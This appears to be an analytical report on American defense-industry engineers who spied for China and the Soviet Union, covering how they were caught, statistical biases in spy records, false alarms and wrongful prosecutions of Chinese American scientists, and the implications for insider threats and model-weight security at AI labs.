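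In several other cases, the first lead came from outside the workplace. The lead on Noshir Gowadia probably came from customs officers who inspected a shipping container, and agents found Dongfan Chung's details while investigating Chi Mak. Undercover operations caught engineers who were looking for a buyer, such as John Charlton, who had retired from Lockheed. Gregory Justice gave satellite information to an undercover FBI officer and received five years in prison, according to Code and Dagger's *How the FBI Foiled 'The Americans'-Style Plot to Steal Satellite Secrets*.

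A defector can expose a spy who has made no mistakes at home. ProPublica reports that a defector betrayed Larry Chin, a CIA translator who spied for China. Herbig dates the start of Chin's spying to 1952, 33 years before his arrest.

Relatives and colleagues sometimes know enough to expose a spy too. John Walker's former wife reported him to the FBI, according to *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997), a study of 139 Americans charged with spying. A coworker's report helped expose the Navy analyst Jonathan Pollard. But colleagues' reports are not known to have helped expose Chung, Gowadia, Mak or Thomas Cavanagh, the Northrop engineer who tried to sell stealth secrets in 1984.

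### Chi Mak

Chi Mak was a senior engineer at Power Paragon in Anaheim, California, which made electrical systems for Navy ships and submarines. He became a US citizen in 1985 and received a Secret clearance in 1996, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Hyphen's *Chinese Spies on the Rise?* (2008). OC Weekly's *The Boring Identity* reported that he had a perfect credit score and no criminal history, so checks of financial and police records would have found nothing suspicious.

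The New York Sun's *FBI Frets in Spy Case Over China* noted that nobody explained at his trial how the investigation began. It cited Bill Gertz, a Washington Times reporter who had written that someone in China's security apparatus identified the family. The government would want to protect such a source, which would explain the silence, but the claim rests on one reporter's account. Edward Appel, a former FBI counterintelligence executive, told the Sun that prosecutors often leave out the intelligence that started a spy case. Defectors and foreign sources may therefore have exposed more spies than the public record shows.

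Agents began watching Mak in early 2004, according to Trend. They had approval from the secret court that authorizes surveillance in foreign intelligence cases. The Los Angeles Times' *Once-hyped Chinese ‘spy’ case goes to the jury* reports that they hid cameras in his house, on light poles across the street and in his employer's parking lot, and put microphones in his car and work cubicle. One camera in the house was aimed at the computer. Agents also read his email and secretly searched the house, according to an affidavit reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Probe Lasted a Year*.

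On October 28, 2005, agents at Los Angeles International Airport arrested Mak's brother, Tai Mak, and Tai's wife, Fuk Li, before they could board a flight to Hong Kong. *United States v. Mak* (Smith, 2012), the appeals court opinion, describes a CD in their luggage with several innocuous files and three encrypted ones. The encrypted files included Mak's writing on the Quiet Electric Drive, a project to reduce the noise that can reveal a submarine. The government also found a document by Mak on solid-state power switches for ships.

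Agents then arrested Mak and his wife, Rebecca Chiu, and searched their home, where they found many more documents on protected military technology. Investigators also had tasking lists from China, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Agent Sentenced to Over 24 Years in Prison* (2008). The lists included requests for information on subjects such as nuclear-powered submarine research, and instructions for Mak to take part in seminars and put what he learned on disks.

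Officials initially told The Washington Times (2005) that the case could prove among the most damaging since Walker's. But in November 2005 a grand jury indicted Mak only for failing to register as a foreign agent. Prosecutors later added charges of conspiracy, attempting to export the two documents without a license, and lying to a federal agent. They never charged him with espionage, and the information at issue was not classified when he tried to send it.

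Mak argued in his defense that the material was already public. He had presented one of the documents at a symposium in the United States in 2004, and his coauthor, Yuri Khersonsky, had presented it in Scotland the year before. The paper on power switches had also appeared at a symposium a few months before the arrests. Defense witnesses testified that anyone could buy some of the material on the American Society of Naval Engineers' website until the government stopped the sales, months after Mak's arrest. Mak said he thought he could legally give the material to three friends in China, one of whom prosecutors called his handler.

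Power Paragon officials testified that the engineers had no permission to present the reports. But two officials from its parent company, L-3 Communications, testified that the paper on switches was not sensitive and that releasing it to China did not threaten national security.

The judge told the jurors to accept that the documents contained information needed to design or build military equipment. The defense could not contest this, because the law bars courts from reviewing the State Department's decisions about what to control. But the government still had to prove that the information was not in the public domain, as in Gowadia's trial, and that Mak knew he was breaking the law. Under the regulations, unlimited distribution at a conference makes information public only if the conference is in the United States and generally open to the public. The presentation in Scotland therefore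 did not qualify, but Mak could seriously argue that the American symposium had made the information public.

The encryption is the best reason to doubt Mak's explanation, because an engineer sending friends his own published papers would have little need for it. Mak's nephew Billy encrypted the files, so Mak may not have chosen the method. But OC Weekly noted that when Mak later asked the trial court to overturn his conviction, he did not explain the encryption. He complained instead that officials had classified the propulsion information 11 months after his arrest.

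The jury convicted Mak in May 2007, and his four relatives then pleaded guilty. In March 2008, Judge Cormac Carney, who later tried Chung, sentenced Mak to 293 months in prison, a little over 24 years, and fined him $50,000. Carney wrote that "we will never know the full extent of the damage". The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2012. Mak died in prison in 2022, aged 82.

The evidence that Mak tried to send these documents is much stronger than the evidence that he had a long career as a spy. Prosecutors called no witness who said he had given China information. They said he had confessed to doing so, but Mak denied confessing, and agents had not recorded that interview, though they recorded others. Sources also disagree about when the spying began. Officials told The Washington Times that the ring had operated since 1990, other authorities alleged more than 20 years of stealing documents,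 and Herbig gives 1983. Gu Weihao's 1987 letter recommending Mak as a safe channel suggests that 1990 is too late.

### Thomas Cavanagh

Thomas Cavanagh was a 40-year-old engineer on Northrop's stealth bomber program, where Gowadia also worked. In late 1984, heavily in debt, he tried to contact Soviet officials in the United States, and the FBI intercepted his attempts. The Los Angeles Times' *Engineer Pleads Guilty to Espionage* cites government sources who indicated that the FBI was monitoring the Soviet consulate in San Francisco and the embassy in Washington.

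Two FBI agents who spoke fluent Russian then posed as Soviet spies. They met Cavanagh three times in the Los Angeles area:

- On December 10, at the Cockatoo Inn in Hawthorne, he offered to sell secrets and said he needed $25,000 to "get the creditors off my back".
- On December 12, at a motel in Bellflower, he handed over manuals and blueprints. He had carried them out of the plant under his coat, according to the FBI's *The Spy Who Struck Out* (2004). He expected to be paid but got nothing.
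- On December 18, at a Hyatt hotel, he gave them more documents and received $25,000. He had agreed to sell more for another $30,000, but the agents arrested him.

Cavanagh told the judge he had suspected the buyers might not be genuine but went ahead because he needed the money. He brought a .45-caliber pistol to the last meeting, unsure whether he would leave the room "in one piece", and gave it to the agents before they arrested him. Taylor and Snow report that he later explained he didn't have "the foggiest idea of how to rob a bank".

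Cavanagh pleaded guilty in March 1985 to two counts of espionage and indicated that he did not believe the agents had entrapped him. His lawyer said Cavanagh felt "the government could have fired him instead". The judge said the documents were highly secret and that giving them to a foreign power would have caused significant damage, according to a press report in the CIA's online reading room. He sentenced Cavanagh to life in prison. Taylor and Snow date the sentence to May 23. The FBI account dates it to March, but that was the month of the plea.

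The FBI could catch Cavanagh quickly because he had to find a buyer, and he looked in places the FBI was watching. According to Taylor and Snow, at least 16 spies since 1976 had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets. In every case the FBI intercepted the approach, met the would-be spy, bought the material and made an arrest. This method would not have caught Chung in the 1980s, because he was already exchanging letters with contacts in China.

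### The engineers compared

Time active runs from the first known act to arrest, except where the table gives the dates of the conduct itself. Most of the dates come from Herbig. "Unknown" means only that the table's sources don't settle the point.

| Engineer and employer | Service before first known act | Time active | What exposed him |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Bell, Hughes | More than 20 years | 2 years 8 months, 1978–1981 | Unknown |
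| Dongfan Chung, Rockwell and Boeing | About 15 years in the industry, 6 of them at Rockwell | Up to 27 years, 1979–2006, with long gaps | The Mak investigation |
| Chi Mak, Power Paragon | Unknown | Up to 22 years, 1983–2005 | Reportedly a source in Chinese security |
| Thomas Cavanagh, Northrop | Unknown | Less than a month, December 1984 | FBI interception, then an undercover operation |
| Ronald Hoffman, Science Applications | Unknown | 3 years 9 months, 1986–1990 | Unknown |
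| John Charlton, Lockheed | Unknown, and he had been retired for 4 years when he began offering documents | 1 year 10 months, 1993–1995 | Undercover operation |
| Noshir Gowadia, Northrop, then self-employed | About 18 years at Northrop, then 13 years elsewhere | 5 years 10 months, 1999–2005 | Probably a customs inspection |
| Sixing Liu, L-3 Communications | Less than 2 years | Unknown | Unknown |
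| Wei Sun, Raytheon | About 10 years | One trip, 2018–2019 | Unknown |
| Chenguang Gong, unnamed company | Less than 4 months | 4 weeks, 2023 | Employer's search |

The durations are inexact. Chung's 27 years begin with his 1979 letter to a professor, but counting from the manuals he sent in 1985 gives about 21. Herbig also gives the date Chung's home was searched as the date of his arrest, but officers did not arrest him until February 2008, on the same day as the suspects in a separate China case described in The Christian Science Monitor's *Four arrested on charges of spying for China*.

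Some dates in the studies also conflict. Taylor and Snow list Bell as active for five years, until June 1983, which must be an error because they date his arrest to 1981 elsewhere in the same article. They treat Charlton's case as a single attempt in the summer of 1993, while Herbig dates his arrest to May 1995.

### How long known spies lasted

PERSEREC's database of 209 Americans provides a larger set of durations. The table gives Herbig's counts, with totals added.

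| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| Stopped before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 (26%) |
| Spied for less than 1 year | 14 | 10 | 14 | 38 (18%) |
| Spied for 1 to 4.9 years | 23 | 16 | 22 | 61 (29%) |
| Spied for 5 years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 (27%) |

The share who spied for at least five years fell from 37 percent in the first period to 26 percent in the 1980s and 18 percent after 1990. Herbig calls this trend heartening for counterespionage. But the fall in the 1980s came entirely from the larger number of people the authorities stopped before they passed any information. Among those who passed information, the share who spied that long was 40 percent in the first period, 42 percent in the 1980s and 25 percent after 1990.

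In their own set of 139 people, Taylor and Snow found that the authorities caught 23 percent of spies in their first attempt at espionage between 1945 and 1977, and 38 percent from 1978 on, excluding defectors who escaped. They give much of the credit to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created the secret court that later approved the surveillance of Mak. Before the act, evidence from warrantless wiretaps could fail in court. Attorneys general approved an average of 177 such surveillances a year from 1965 to 1974, while the new court approved an average of 530 a year from 1980 to 1994.

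The act probably helped. In Cavanagh's case, the judge rejected a challenge to evidence gathered under it. But the young servicemen who tried to sell secrets did so in the same decade. If more amateurs call a monitored embassy, the share caught at the first attempt rises even if investigators have not improved. The two studies cannot separate these explanations.

Seven of the engineers in the earlier table are in Herbig's database. The authorities stopped two of them, Cavanagh and Charlton, before they passed anything, about the same share as in the whole database. Three of the seven (43 percent), Chung, Mak and Gowadia, spied for five years or more, compared with 27 percent of everyone in the database. This is too little evidence to conclude that engineers spy for longer. The same investigation exposed Chung and Mak, and Gowadia spied for only three years if he began with the first message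 for which the jury convicted him, in October 2002. All three are well known partly because their cases were unusual.

### Why the records favor quick arrests

These studies include only spies whom somebody has exposed. The effect on the figures can be large, as a simple calculation shows.

If the authorities caught 5 percent of active spies each year and no spy ever stopped voluntarily, a spy's chance of lasting ten years would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. The authorities would therefore catch about 40 percent of spies within a decade, half within 13 to 14 years, and 79 percent within 30 years. The average spy would last 20 years.

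Now suppose 100 people start spying in the same year and a researcher examines the public cases ten years later. The authorities have caught 40 of them, 23 in the first five years, and those 40 spied for about five years on average. The other 60 are still active and are missing from the data. The true average for all 100 is four times as high, so a reader who relies on the public cases could easily underestimate how long spies usually last.

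Ten people on Herbig's list began spying before 1990, but the authorities did not arrest them until 2004 or later, about 19 years or more after each had started. A researcher working in 2003 would have missed all ten, including Chung and Mak. Adding them later made arrests look slower for the earlier periods. The group that began after 1990 has had less time for such additions, and at least six of its members began in 2011 or later, too late to have spied for five years by the end of 2015. Part of the fall to 18 percent may therefore disappear as investigators find more old cases.

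Spies also differ in how easy they are to catch. In a hypothetical group of 200 spies, 100 are amateurs who telephone embassies and 100 are careful people with a safe channel to a foreign service. If the authorities catch nearly all the amateurs but only 2 percent of the careful spies each year, the known cases after ten years will include about 100 amateurs and 18 careful spies. Amateurs will make up about 85 percent of the known cases, although they were only half of the people who spied. Taylor and Snow found so many foolish mistakes that they worried a skilled spy might be very hard to catch.

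Some spies stop spying before they are caught. If 10 percent of those still free quit each year and nobody ever investigated them afterward, a 5 percent annual chance of being caught would eventually expose only about a third of all spies. The known cases would last about seven years on average. An average of seven years in the records could therefore mean that the authorities catch most spies fairly soon, or that most spies quit without anyone noticing.

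The records can also make spying look longer than it was, because a spy may be arrested long after he stops. Robert Lipka, a soldier who worked at the National Security Agency, spied from 1965 to 1974, according to Taylor and Snow, but Herbig dates his arrest to 1996. Counting to his arrest would more than triple the apparent length of his spying.

### What this means for typical duration

The records are good evidence that spying can last for years, since at least 56 Americans kept it up for five or more.

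They also suggest that people who approach a closely watched embassy, as Cavanagh did, are likely to be arrested quickly. The exact chance is unknown because nobody can count the approaches the FBI missed.

The records do not show how long a typical engineer spies or what share of engineers who spy are ever caught, because both figures require a count of the people who escaped notice. Foreign archives can sometimes supply part of that count. The East German security ministry's files, for example, listed informants whether or not the West had found them. No comparable list of China's or Russia's recent sources in American industry is public.

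## False alarms and people wrongly suspected

Investigators could probably find some undetected spies by treating more people as suspects. But the base rate, the share of people screened who are spies, is so low that even a very accurate test would mostly flag innocent people.

### How often a flag would be right

Suppose that a million employees include ten spies, and that a test catches 90 percent of spies and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. A million is close to the number of contractor staff in continuous vetting, but ten is an assumption, because nobody knows the real number of spies. The test would flag nine spies and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,100 of the people flagged would be a spy.

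In a firm of 3,000 people with one spy, the test has a 90 percent chance of flagging the spy and wrongly flags about 30 other people, so about one flag in 34 is correct. But few firms know that they have a spy. If there is only a 10 percent chance of one, the test still wrongly flags about 30 people, but the expected number of spies it flags drops from 0.9 to 0.09, so about one flag in 330 is correct.

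A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. The table's last column assumes that security staff apply an equally accurate second check to everyone the first one flagged.

| | Expected spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right | Right after a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 people, ten spies | 9 | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 13 |
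| 3,000 people, one spy | 0.9 | About 30 | 1 in 34 | Almost 3 in 4 |
| 3,000 people, 10% chance of one spy | 0.09 | About 30 | 1 in 330 | About 1 in 5 |

In the large workforce, the second check cuts the number of innocent people under suspicion from 10,000 to 100. It also mistakenly clears about one of the nine spies.

It is hard to make the second check independent of the first. If the first looks for trips to China and the second for phone calls to China, an engineer with a mother in Shanghai may fail both for the same innocent reason. If half of the innocent people fail the second check, only about one in 620 of the remaining flags is correct. Records of who copied which files would make a better second check, because having a mother in Shanghai does not make an innocent engineer more likely to copy files.

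The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers 10,000 employees, of whom 20 are serious security violators. A polygraph set to catch 16 of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, even if it were more accurate than polygraphs are likely to be in practice. Examiners can reduce false alarms by treating only stronger reactions as signs of lying, but then more spies pass.

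The same test can be nearly useless for screening but helpful in an investigation. In another of the National Research Council's examples, a positive result is correct 0.4 percent of the time when one person in 1,000 is deceptive, but 81 percent of the time when investigators already have grounds to think a suspect is as likely guilty as not.

Whether false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens next. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out that most fire alarms are false, but they cause little inconvenience and sometimes save lives. A quick look at an engineer's download records also causes little inconvenience. However, the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were in effect suspended for years. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) warned that fear of a false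 result could also drive skilled staff away.

### Lee, Chen and Xi

Three scientists born in Taiwan or China became the best-known examples of people accused wrongly or on weak evidence. None worked for a defense contractor, but a contractor's security office might find the same kinds of evidence that were used against them.

In 1999, the government suspected Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, of stealing nuclear weapons designs for China. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, by the legal scholar Kim (2018), recounts that he lost his job and that prosecutors charged him with 59 counts under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act. Several of the counts carried a possible life sentence.

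Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement. The government lacked evidence of espionage, and in September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling data and was released the same day. The judge, James Parker, apologized to him and criticized the government's conduct, according to *Testimony of John C. Yang* (Yang, 2026), a civil rights group's submission to Congress. The plea is evidence that Lee mishandled data, but not that he gave anything to China. It is weaker evidence than a guilty plea usually is, because pleading guilty got him out of solitary confinement.

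Sherry Chen, a flood forecaster at the National Weather Service in Ohio, sent publicly available information to a former classmate in China and referred him to a colleague for more. The colleague reported her. The Commerce Department's internal security unit began investigating her in 2012, and she later faced charges of illegally downloading data from a restricted database and making false statements. She could have received 25 years in prison.

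According to the ACLU's *In Historic Settlement, U.S. Government to Pay Wrongly Prosecuted Chinese American Scientist*, the database charge depended on Chen's using a password her whole office shared to access a database relevant to her work. One alleged lie concerned when she had last seen the classmate. She had answered "I think, 2011", but it was 2012. Prosecutors dropped all charges in 2015.

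The Commerce Department fired Xiafen Chen anyway in March 2016, on charges that included untrustworthiness and misrepresentation, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Xiafen Chen v. Department of Commerce* (2018). The board's administrative judge called her the victim of a "gross injustice" and ordered her reinstatement. But the judge left a 15-day suspension in place and found no proof of her claims of discrimination based on race and origin, according to GovExec's *Merit Board Judge Reinstates Commerce Scientist Accused of Spying* (2018).

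The department appealed, then settled with Chen in 2022. She received $550,000 and an annuity valued at $1.25 million over ten years. The ACLU, which helped represent her, calls the investigation part of a broad pattern of discrimination against Chinese Americans. A Senate report had described the security unit as a "rogue, unaccountable police force" that opened frivolous investigations. The evidence that the government wronged Chen is strong, but its motive is less certain given the judge's ruling.

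Xi Xiaoxing chaired the physics department at Temple University when a dozen armed FBI agents arrested him at home in May 2015. Prosecutors accused him of sending China the design of a "pocket heater", a secret device used in superconductor research, and charged him with four counts of wire fraud. Their main evidence was an email to researchers in China with blueprints attached. The blueprints showed a different device, which was patented and public. Prosecutors dropped the case, but Temple had already put Xi on leave and removed him as chair.

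Xi learned of the investigation only when he was arrested. Kim argues that prosecutors charged both Xi and Chen too early, and that Xi could have explained the blueprints immediately if agents had asked. Questioning a suspect is risky because a real spy might destroy evidence or flee, but agents could have shown the blueprints to an independent superconductor specialist without alerting Xi. The specialist's reading would have provided a second check because it would not have depended on suspicions about Xi's contacts.

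### Identified spies by birthplace

The fullest count of spies by birthplace comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, Nowrasteh (2021) identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil from 1990 to 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad, 583 in the United States, and 12 had unknown origins.

The count includes 815 people who broke the Arms Export Control Act, many of them by smuggling weapons. For example, 281 of them supplied people in Mexico, probably drug cartels and other criminals. The right half of the table leaves out all 815.

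| Birthplace | Spies | Identified per year | Spies, without arms-export cases | Identified per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 583 | 1 in 13.1 million | 296 | 1 in 25.8 million |
| All foreign countries | 890 | 1 in 2.2 million | 374 | 1 in 5.3 million |
| China | 184 | 1 in 404,000 | 121 | 1 in 614,000 |
| Mexico | 172 | 1 in 3.2 million | Outside the top ten | Not listed |
| Iran | 84 | 1 in 120,000 | 60 | 1 in 168,000 |
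| Taiwan | 41 | 1 in 517,000 | 27 | 1 in 785,000 |
| Russia | 35 | 1 in 499,000 | 19 | 1 in 919,000 |

Neither count is ideal for studying engineers. The full count mixes engineers with gun smugglers, while the smaller one leaves out people such as Mozaffar Khazaee, who tried to send Iran data on military jet engines that he had taken from his employer.

Nowrasteh's rates are also rough. He included temporary arrivals as well as residents in the foreign-born population, so a tourist who stayed a week counts as much as someone who lived in the country all year. This makes the rates for foreign-born residents look too low. On the other hand, a fair comparison for an employer would cover only people with access to secrets. If immigrants from China are more likely than other residents to work in technical jobs, part of their higher rate reflects greater opportunity to spy.

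Birthplace is also a poor guide to which country someone serves. Of the 276 people who spied for China, 171 were born there, 65 in the United States, and the rest in Taiwan, India and 13 other places.

### Kim's study of defendants

*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021), sponsored by the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization, covers 276 people charged under the Act from 1996 to 2020. It updates Kim's 2018 study of 187 people charged between 1997 and 2015. Court records do not normally give a defendant's race, so Kim inferred it from names. In the 2021 study, 137 defendants had Western names, 104 had Chinese names, 25 had other Asian names, and 10 had names that were Arabic or unclear.

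Kim classed defendants as possibly innocent if a jury acquitted them, if prosecutors dropped every charge, or if their only convictions were for false statements or similar offenses arising from the investigation.

| | Asian names | Western names |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly innocent | 26% | 11% |
| Average sentence if convicted | 23 months | 12 months |
| Went to prison if convicted | 75% | 51% |
| Denied bail | 7.5% | 1.6% |
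| Justice Department press release about the charges | 80% | 51% |

Among defendants of Asian descent whom Kim coded as US citizens, a third were possibly innocent.

The first row is the most important because it does not depend on how many people in each group commit crimes. If prosecutors required equally strong evidence against everyone, cases against each group should fail about equally often. But the difference could have other causes. Cases involving China may be harder to prove, for example because witnesses are abroad.

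Defendants labeled possibly innocent may also be guilty. Prosecutors sometimes drop charges because a judge has excluded key evidence or because the defendant will testify against someone else. Kim acknowledges this, but still concludes in the report's summary that false accusations were more than twice as common among people with Asian names, which goes beyond the data.

The numbers are small. In the 2018 study, 14 Asian defendants were possibly innocent. The update also leaves out 17 people who were abroad when they were charged, 16 of them of Chinese descent. Counting them as guilty, as the earlier study did with fugitives, would lower the 26 percent to about 22 percent, still twice the figure for Western names.

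The sentencing gap is weaker evidence of bias, because Kim could not control for how serious the crimes were. Stanford SCCEI's research brief *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* reports that share prices of companies that had allegedly lost secrets reacted much less when the defendants were of Chinese descent, which suggests that investors did not consider those thefts more serious. However, investors might worry more about a domestic rival than about a buyer in China.

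People of Chinese descent made up 16 percent of defendants before 2009 and more than half afterward. Lewis (2021) explains in *What We Know—and Know We Don’t Know—About Economic Espionage and Being ‘Chinese’* that researchers cannot tell from the share of people charged how much reflects biased enforcement and how much reflects real differences in offending. In *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, Mulvenon criticizes Kim's methods and data more broadly and argues that the key variable is nationality, not ethnicity.

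In *Commentary on Andrew Kim's White Paper*, ACLU lawyers Gorski and Toomey (2021) criticize Kim's study for omitting the many charges that prosecutors bring under other laws. This is a serious gap, since Lee, Chen and Xi all faced such charges and so are not in the data.

### The China Initiative and its effects

In November 2018 the Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit. The department ended it in February 2022.

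Some of the cases involved serious spying. Ron Hansen, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, and Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, both tried to pass defense information to China. But only 19 of the 77 cases in an MIT Technology Review analysis cited by Yang included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In 2020, according to Yang, a senior official told all 94 US attorneys' districts to bring cases of Chinese espionage or theft. Demanding cases from every district is likely to produce more false alarms, because it pushes investigators in districts with few spies to pursue weaker leads.

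Universities were an especially unlikely place to find trade secret theft because academic researchers publish most of what they find. Kim found that only 3 percent of Economic Espionage Act cases alleged theft from academic or government research institutions. Prosecutors nevertheless indicted nearly two dozen academics under the initiative, most of them over errors in government paperwork or alleged false statements, according to Law360's *'Overheated'*.

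Sources disagree about how those cases ended. Law360 counted more dismissals than convictions. Rowe, in the William & Mary Law Review, says almost all the professors were convicted of some crime, though none was charged with economic espionage. Those convictions therefore do not show that the professors were spies. The two sources may have counted different groups of academics or done so at different times.

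Andrew Lelling, the US attorney in Massachusetts and a member of the initiative's steering committee, said "you want a little bit of fear out there" in defense of official letters that had questioned researchers' foreign ties.

There is evidence that the fear also affected people with nothing to hide. Yang cites a 2021 survey by the Committee of 100 and the University of Arizona that found a widespread chilling effect among academics of Asian descent. Engineers at MIT described a "psychological fear" among scientists of Chinese origin, and MIT, Stanford and Yale publicly warned that the climate was driving talented researchers to leave or stay away.

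These reports are better evidence of fear than of how many scientists left. Yang also points to the first two-year decline in new international students, which coincided with the initiative. But that decline covers students from every country, and the government was tightening visa rules for Chinese students at the time, so the decline cannot be used to measure the effect of the prosecutions.

An older aerospace case shows how much harm losing even one scientist can do. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, had helped the United States in the Second World War. In the 1950s officials accused him of being a Communist sympathizer and a spy, but never charged him. Gary Locke, chairman of the Committee of 100, recounts in a letter published with Kim's report that Qian went to China in 1955 and became the "Father of Chinese Rocketry".

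### Should national origin count?

An investigator who ignores a person's origin discards some evidence. In Nowrasteh's full count, people born in China were about 32 times as likely per year to become identified spies as people born in the United States. Recruiters also use origin. Gu Weihao appealed to Dongfan Chung's attachment to China, and John Demers of the Justice Department described a persistent Chinese effort to recruit Americans of Chinese descent.

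The best reply is that these figures count only the spies investigators found, and investigators find more spies in the groups they search more. Kim compares this with traffic police who mostly stop Black drivers to search for drugs, then treat the arrests as proof that they were right. Biased searching could considerably inflate the rate for people born in China. But it would have to be extreme to explain a 32-fold difference on its own, so part of the gap is probably real.

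That argument applies to birthplace, not ancestry. Nowrasteh found only five US-born spies of Chinese descent, or 0.9 percent of native-born spies. Native-born people of Chinese descent make up about 1.1 percent of the whole US population. Five people are too few for a precise rate, but the figures give no reason to suspect someone because of a Chinese name.

Being born in China is weak evidence that someone is a spy. Each year, about one in 404,000 people born there was identified as one. Even if the authorities found only a tenth of the spies, the true figure would be about one in 40,000. A check for Chinese birth would also miss 38 percent of the people who spied for China, including Noshir Gowadia, who grew up in Bombay. Suspicion based on birthplace would fall almost entirely on innocent people, and it could drive away scientists whom the United States needs. Nowrasteh concludes that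 the danger does not justify a ban on travel and immigration from China, though it does justify excluding individuals who pose a threat.

Someone who favors using origin could point out that nobody has to act on it alone. If an engineer has already copied hundreds of files without explanation, a higher starting probability does make spying more likely, and overlooking a spy can mean decades of losses. But by then investigators can get much more informative evidence than a birthplace by examining the files, asking the engineer's manager whether the work required them, and finding out where they went.

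Investigators may also count a person's origin twice, first when choosing whom to investigate and again when interpreting what they find. Kim suggests that prosecutors may see ambiguous evidence as conclusive when it fits their image of a Chinese spy. Focusing on one group also leaves less attention for everyone else. INSA (2022), an industry group, argues that bias makes insider threat programs less effective.

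Specific foreign ties are different from national origin. An undisclosed meeting with a Chinese aviation official is evidence about an engineer's conduct, and investigators should ask the same questions about it whether the engineer was born in China or the United States.

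## What the cases imply for long-serving staff at AI labs

AI labs, like defense contractors, are private companies whose engineers create secrets that foreign governments want. But the labs are much younger than Boeing or Northrop, their most valuable secret can fit on a portable drive, and the government does not vet most of their staff.

### Young companies with few veterans

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too young to have employees who have served as long as Dongfan Chung, who spent about 29 years at Rockwell and Boeing. OpenAI was founded in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and xAI in 2023, so even at OpenAI nobody can have worked for more than about 11 years. DeepMind dates from 2010, but Google, which bought it in 2014, is old enough to have comparable veterans. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 after 27 years, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite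 AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left DeepMind earlier that year after nearly 13 years.

The best public figures on retention come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which found that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. These people joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so the figures may not describe more recent hires. If people kept leaving at the same rate, half the hires would be gone after about six years at Anthropic and about three and a half at OpenAI, where about one in seven would stay for ten years.

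Rapid hiring lowers the typical length of service further. Zeki Data, a British firm whose figures Nolan reports, estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 97 percent a year at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic. At those rates, at least 49 percent of these staff at OpenAI and 60 percent at Anthropic joined within the past year, and at most 13 percent at OpenAI and 6 percent at Anthropic could have been there for three years. DeepMind's staff grew by 27 percent a year, so up to half could have three years' service. These estimates are rough because Zeki relies on public information and growth varies from year to year.

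A "long-serving" engineer at a young lab may have been there only three or four years, but may have helped build the first training systems and kept access to all of them.

Insiders also include staff who are not engineers. Ruby Schuler, a secretary at a defense contractor, let her lover copy Secret documents there. SignalFire (2026) estimates that recruiting and human resources, finance and legal staff make up about a sixth of the workforce at six leading AI labs.

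The labs do not seem to publish how many of their staff were born abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The count includes universities and does not record birthplace, so it is only a rough guide to the labs. But it suggests that if a lab treated Chinese origin as a warning sign, it would suspect a large share of the people it most wants to hire.

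### What the labs say about insiders

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, voluntarily promised the White House that they would give access to model weights only to people whose jobs required it and set up programs to detect insider threats. Since January 2026, the California law SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company.

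The labs have published more about their technical controls than about how they vet people. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its staff vetting and was allowing only approved employees to discuss some projects. A lab can check references, criminal records and past employment, but it cannot search the government databases used in continuous vetting. The government vets lab employees only if they need a security clearance, for example to work on a classified contract.

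Anthropic was unusually clear about what its security was not designed to stop. In May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave its network. However, its policy at the time excluded "sophisticated insiders", including employees who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that Anthropic had weakened its standard shortly before declaring it met, and that the exception could cover many employees. An engineer who had built up access over several years would probably fall under the exception.

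The most detailed outside study is *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research institute RAND in 2024. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. It recommends keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and running insider threat programs. According to the report, labs could not yet withstand the most capable states and would probably need government help to do so. DeepMind has used RAND's levels to set its security goals, though this does not show that it has met them.

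### Three insider cases

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Three years later he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, and by April 2023 he had taken more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. In June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

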